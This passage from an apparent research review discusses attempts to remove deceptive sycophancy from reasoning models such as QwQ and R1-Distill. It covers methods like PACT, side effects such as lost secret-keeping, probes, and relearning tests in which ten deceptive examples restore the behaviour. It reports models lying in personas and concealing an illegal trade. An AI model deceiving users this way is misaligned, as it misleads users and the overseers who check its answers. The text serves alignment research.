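| New MASK prompts with a persona | 44.1% | 20.9% | 34.5% | 17.5% |

The edit carried over well to other forms of sycophancy but only halved how often the models lied in a persona, a behavior that made up a small part of the training data. In a simulated stock-trading task, none of the edits made the models less likely to conceal an illegal trade. A developer could reasonably claim that the models rarely flatter users into false beliefs, but not that they rarely deceive.

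### Lost secrets and unchanged benchmarks

An edit can also remove too much. These models must still obey legitimate system prompts, some of which ask them to withhold information. Tang and Khanna gave the models 30 secrets to keep, such as plans for a surprise party, and 500 formatting instructions in system prompts. They also counted how often the models' reasoning on pressured questions mentioned the user.

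| | Secrets kept, of 30 | Instructions followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, original | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
| QwQ, PACT | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| R1-Distill, original | 28 | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| R1-Distill, counterfactual distillation | 2 | 54.8% | 14% |
| R1-Distill, PACT | 25 | 81.4% | 97.8% |

After counterfactual distillation, both models kept only two secrets. Scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge) fell by less than one point or rose. Neither benchmark uses a system prompt, so neither could reveal the damage.

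The training targets are the cause. The original model wrote its neutral answers without the pressured system prompt, so a model trained to reproduce them with that prompt present learns to behave as if it weren't there. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. When the user asked about a secret, the edited model often dropped its role, answered as a generic assistant and listed the secret among several possibilities.

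PACT needs both of its additions to avoid this. With only the passage about the pressure, the models kept 9 and 6 secrets. With only the retain set, they kept 26 and 24, but their reasoning mentioned the user in just 40% and 15% of cases, which matters to anyone who monitors the reasoning for signs of pressure.

The retain set contained 20 other secret-keeping scenarios, so PACT's score shows that the skill extends to new secrets, but it doesn't show that every legitimate use of a system prompt survived. One use did change. When the user suggested the correct answer to a question that R1-Distill could answer unaided, the original model agreed 96% of the time and the PACT model 77%. On questions that the models couldn't answer themselves, agreement with a correct user fell from 82% to 30% on QwQ and from 81% to 25% on R1-Distill. Tang and Khanna regard the drops on these harder questions as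 a change of policy, since a model that can't answer a question can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one, but that doesn't explain the drop to 77% on questions R1-Distill could answer.

The researchers combine removal and side effects in one score, the product of a forgetting score and a retention score, each between 0 and 1. PACT scores 0.94 on QwQ and 0.86 on R1-Distill, while no other method exceeds 0.77 on QwQ or 0.60 on R1-Distill. Half of the forgetting score comes from the matcher's accuracy figures, so the 0.42 for NPO on QwQ is probably too low.

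### What the probes could read

Tang and Khanna recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token in every eighth layer and trained linear probes to tell pressured prompts from neutral ones. The probes were 99% accurate on the original models and 93% to 99% accurate after counterfactual distillation. Tang and Khanna did not probe the PACT models.

This does not show that a tendency to deceive survived. The pressured sycophancy prompts contain a system prompt and a suggested answer, while the neutral ones contain only the question. A classifier given only the text could separate them perfectly, and a probe on a model that had never deceived anyone presumably could too. An honest model that keeps secrets also has to process its system prompt.

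The probe relevant to deception instead predicts whether the original model gave in on a particular question. Even on the original models, it did little better than guessing, scoring at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for R1-Distill, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tang and Khanna therefore say they can't determine from these activations whether a precursor of giving in survived the edit.

The test of QwQ and R1-Distill may have probed too early. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) probed four smaller reasoning models for signs that they were about to adopt a user's wrong answer. The probes were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt, where chance was 50%, and 73% to 78% accurate at the sentence in the reasoning that committed the model to the wrong answer. A better test would probe during the reasoning and have the original and edited models process the same reasoning text, so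 that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting differences in wording. It would also need to compare the probe with a classifier given only the text, which did better than the probe on one of the four models.

Tang and Khanna also measured the direction from the average neutral vector to the average pressured one. At layer 8, this direction was nearly the same before and after the edit. At layer 56 of 64, the position of pressured prompts along the original direction moved from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1-Distill. They suggest that the edit works through this late-layer shift, and that a few steps of training can cancel it.

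That would resemble edit A in the toy model, which left the signal alone and cancelled its effect near the output. But the measurement only shows that the activations moved. The edited models had also learned to start their reasoning without mentioning the user, and vectors so close to the output partly reflect the words a model is about to write. The shift might also reflect context blindness rather than honesty. Probing the PACT models, which are honest without being blind to the context, would help separate these explanations.

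*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports a similar case. Training against sycophancy cut agreement with false claims by 93% in one model and 46% in another, while an internal signal that marks statements as false stayed almost unchanged. Pandey concludes that such training masks the circuit behind sycophancy without removing it. But an honest model needs the signal that persisted. Silencing the attention heads that carry it in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%.

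### Ten examples that bring the deception back

In the relearning test, Tang and Khanna trained the edited models for ten steps on pressured questions with deceptive answers, one example per step. The examples came either from the forget set or from ten questions that the models had never seen in training. The figures are the share of held-out questions that the string matcher flagged:

| | Before | After ten forget-set examples | After ten unseen examples |
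|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, original | 71.1% | 76.6% | — |
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 1.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill, original | 63.1% | 66.0% | — |
| R1-Distill, counterfactual distillation | 4.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| R1-Distill, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The matcher somewhat overcounts the deception that returned. In an audit of relearned answers, apparently from the models trained with counterfactual distillation, 61% to 69% of the flags after unseen examples were correct. If the same holds for PACT, the true rates are about 44% to 50% for QwQ and 47% to 54% for R1-Distill. QwQ would then have regained most of its original deception, and R1-Distill about all of it.

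A model without the tendency might learn it just as fast. The pressured system prompt is an explicit instruction to agree with the user, and the PACT models still follow other system prompts. Ten examples might be enough to teach any model that follows system prompts to follow this one too.

To control for this, Tang and Khanna trained the original models on the same ten forget-set examples and looked only at questions where those models had not given in before. After this training, QwQ gave in on 44% of these questions and R1-Distill on 31%. They conclude that the examples restore deception far more readily than they create it.

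The control doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covers only the questions on which an original model held firm, whereas the edited models' figures cover all the questions. Those resistant questions are probably the ones where the original is hardest to sway. On QwQ, PACT's 59.3% is compatible with a rate of 44% on the resistant questions, as in the control, and 66% on the rest. On R1-Distill, PACT's 78.6% requires a rate of at least about 40% on the resistant questions, compared with 31% in the control, but that is a difference of three or four questions.

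The original model isn't a reference model either, since it already had the tendency. A model without the tendency might have learned even more slowly, which would strengthen the researchers' case. The training also differed from the test that produced the highest figures. Only three of the ten forget-set examples for QwQ concerned sycophancy, whereas all ten unseen examples did.

Other studies have used closer controls. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares associations that a model once learned with matched ones that it never learned. In another group, the model had practiced the same queries with wrong answers, which gave no reliable advantage. *UNO* (2025) compares edited image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten images. After the same further training, every edited model produced more of the forgotten material than the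 retrained one on pictures of faces, but less on handwritten digits. Without such a comparison, a return that is slower than ordinary learning can look alarming.

For deception, researchers could take a model that resists such system prompts, teach one copy to give in, and then remove the behavior from that copy with PACT. If part of the behavior remained, ten examples should bring it back faster in that copy than in an untaught one. More immediately, researchers could compare the existing edited and original models on the same resistant questions. This needs no new training because Tang and Khanna have released every answer.

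Harmless further training did not undo the removal. After counterfactual distillation and 100 further training steps on the model's own honest answers to neutral questions, the flagged rate was 2.2% on QwQ and 5.8% on R1-Distill, about one percentage point higher than before the further training. This suggests that the removal would survive a customer's training on honest material, but training on effusive customer-service replies might give a different result. Nobody has run even the honest version of this test on PACT.

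How quickly the behavior returns also depends on details that have nothing to do with deception. The edits are LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights. When Tang and Khanna merged QwQ's counterfactual distillation adapter into the main weights and trained a new adapter on the ten forget-set examples, the flagged rate was 2% to 3%, instead of 65.2%. After 25 examples it was 88.3%, so someone who had stopped at ten would have wrongly reported that the removal was robust.

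Training that simulates the attack in advance has a similar limit. Adding it to counterfactual distillation held the rate after ten forget-set examples to 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on R1-Distill, but tripling the attacker's learning rate raised these figures to 72.9% and 49.5%. The hardened QwQ model still kept only 2 of the 30 secrets, and its reasoning mentioned the user in 7% of cases.

### The missing patching experiment

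The relearning results show that if the edited weights are published, anyone with ten examples can make the models deceptive again. The results don't establish whether the mechanism behind the deception is still there. Activation patching could test that without training the model further, but Tang and Khanna didn't do any.

The most direct experiment would test the paper's explanation by running the edited model on a pressured question and moving its layer-56 activations back along the measured direction, from −171 to +176 in QwQ. If the model then affirmed the false claim, and a random change of the same size had no such effect, a researcher could conclude that the late shift had kept the deception out of its answers.

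A broader experiment would copy activations from the edited model into the original, one layer at a time, while both process the same pressured question. There is no reference model, but the original model's neutral run could supply the baseline:

share erased = fall in deception with the edited model's activations / fall in deception with neutral activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), copying activations at every layer from runs on neutral prompts into runs on prompts that pressured the model made the small model Gemma 2 2B avoid sycophancy 86% of the time.

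The result would be harder to interpret for PACT, which is supposed to register the pressure. Its early layers should still carry the user's claim, so copying their activations into the original model should still make that model give in, even if the edit had completely cut the link from the claim to the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, show which layers to check instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion begins to affect the last prompt token around layer 12, and the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onward. If PACT's activations still made the original model give in well after the corresponding point in QwQ, the edit would be acting only near the output. If PACT's activations there made the original model as honest as neutral activations do, the edit would have cut the link earlier.

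That study's models answer at once, while QwQ and R1-Distill reason first, so the copying would have to cover the reasoning as well as the prompt. The method in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) could be adapted for this. They copied the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens between a model and its LoRA-trained version, in both directions. For sycophancy, the effect generally depended on also copying the vectors for the words the model had generated. They studied behaviors that training had added, in models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the method has yet to be tried on a removed behavior. Pandey found it impractical to patch attention heads one by one at 32 billion parameters, but copying a whole layer at a time would take only 64 patched runs per question.
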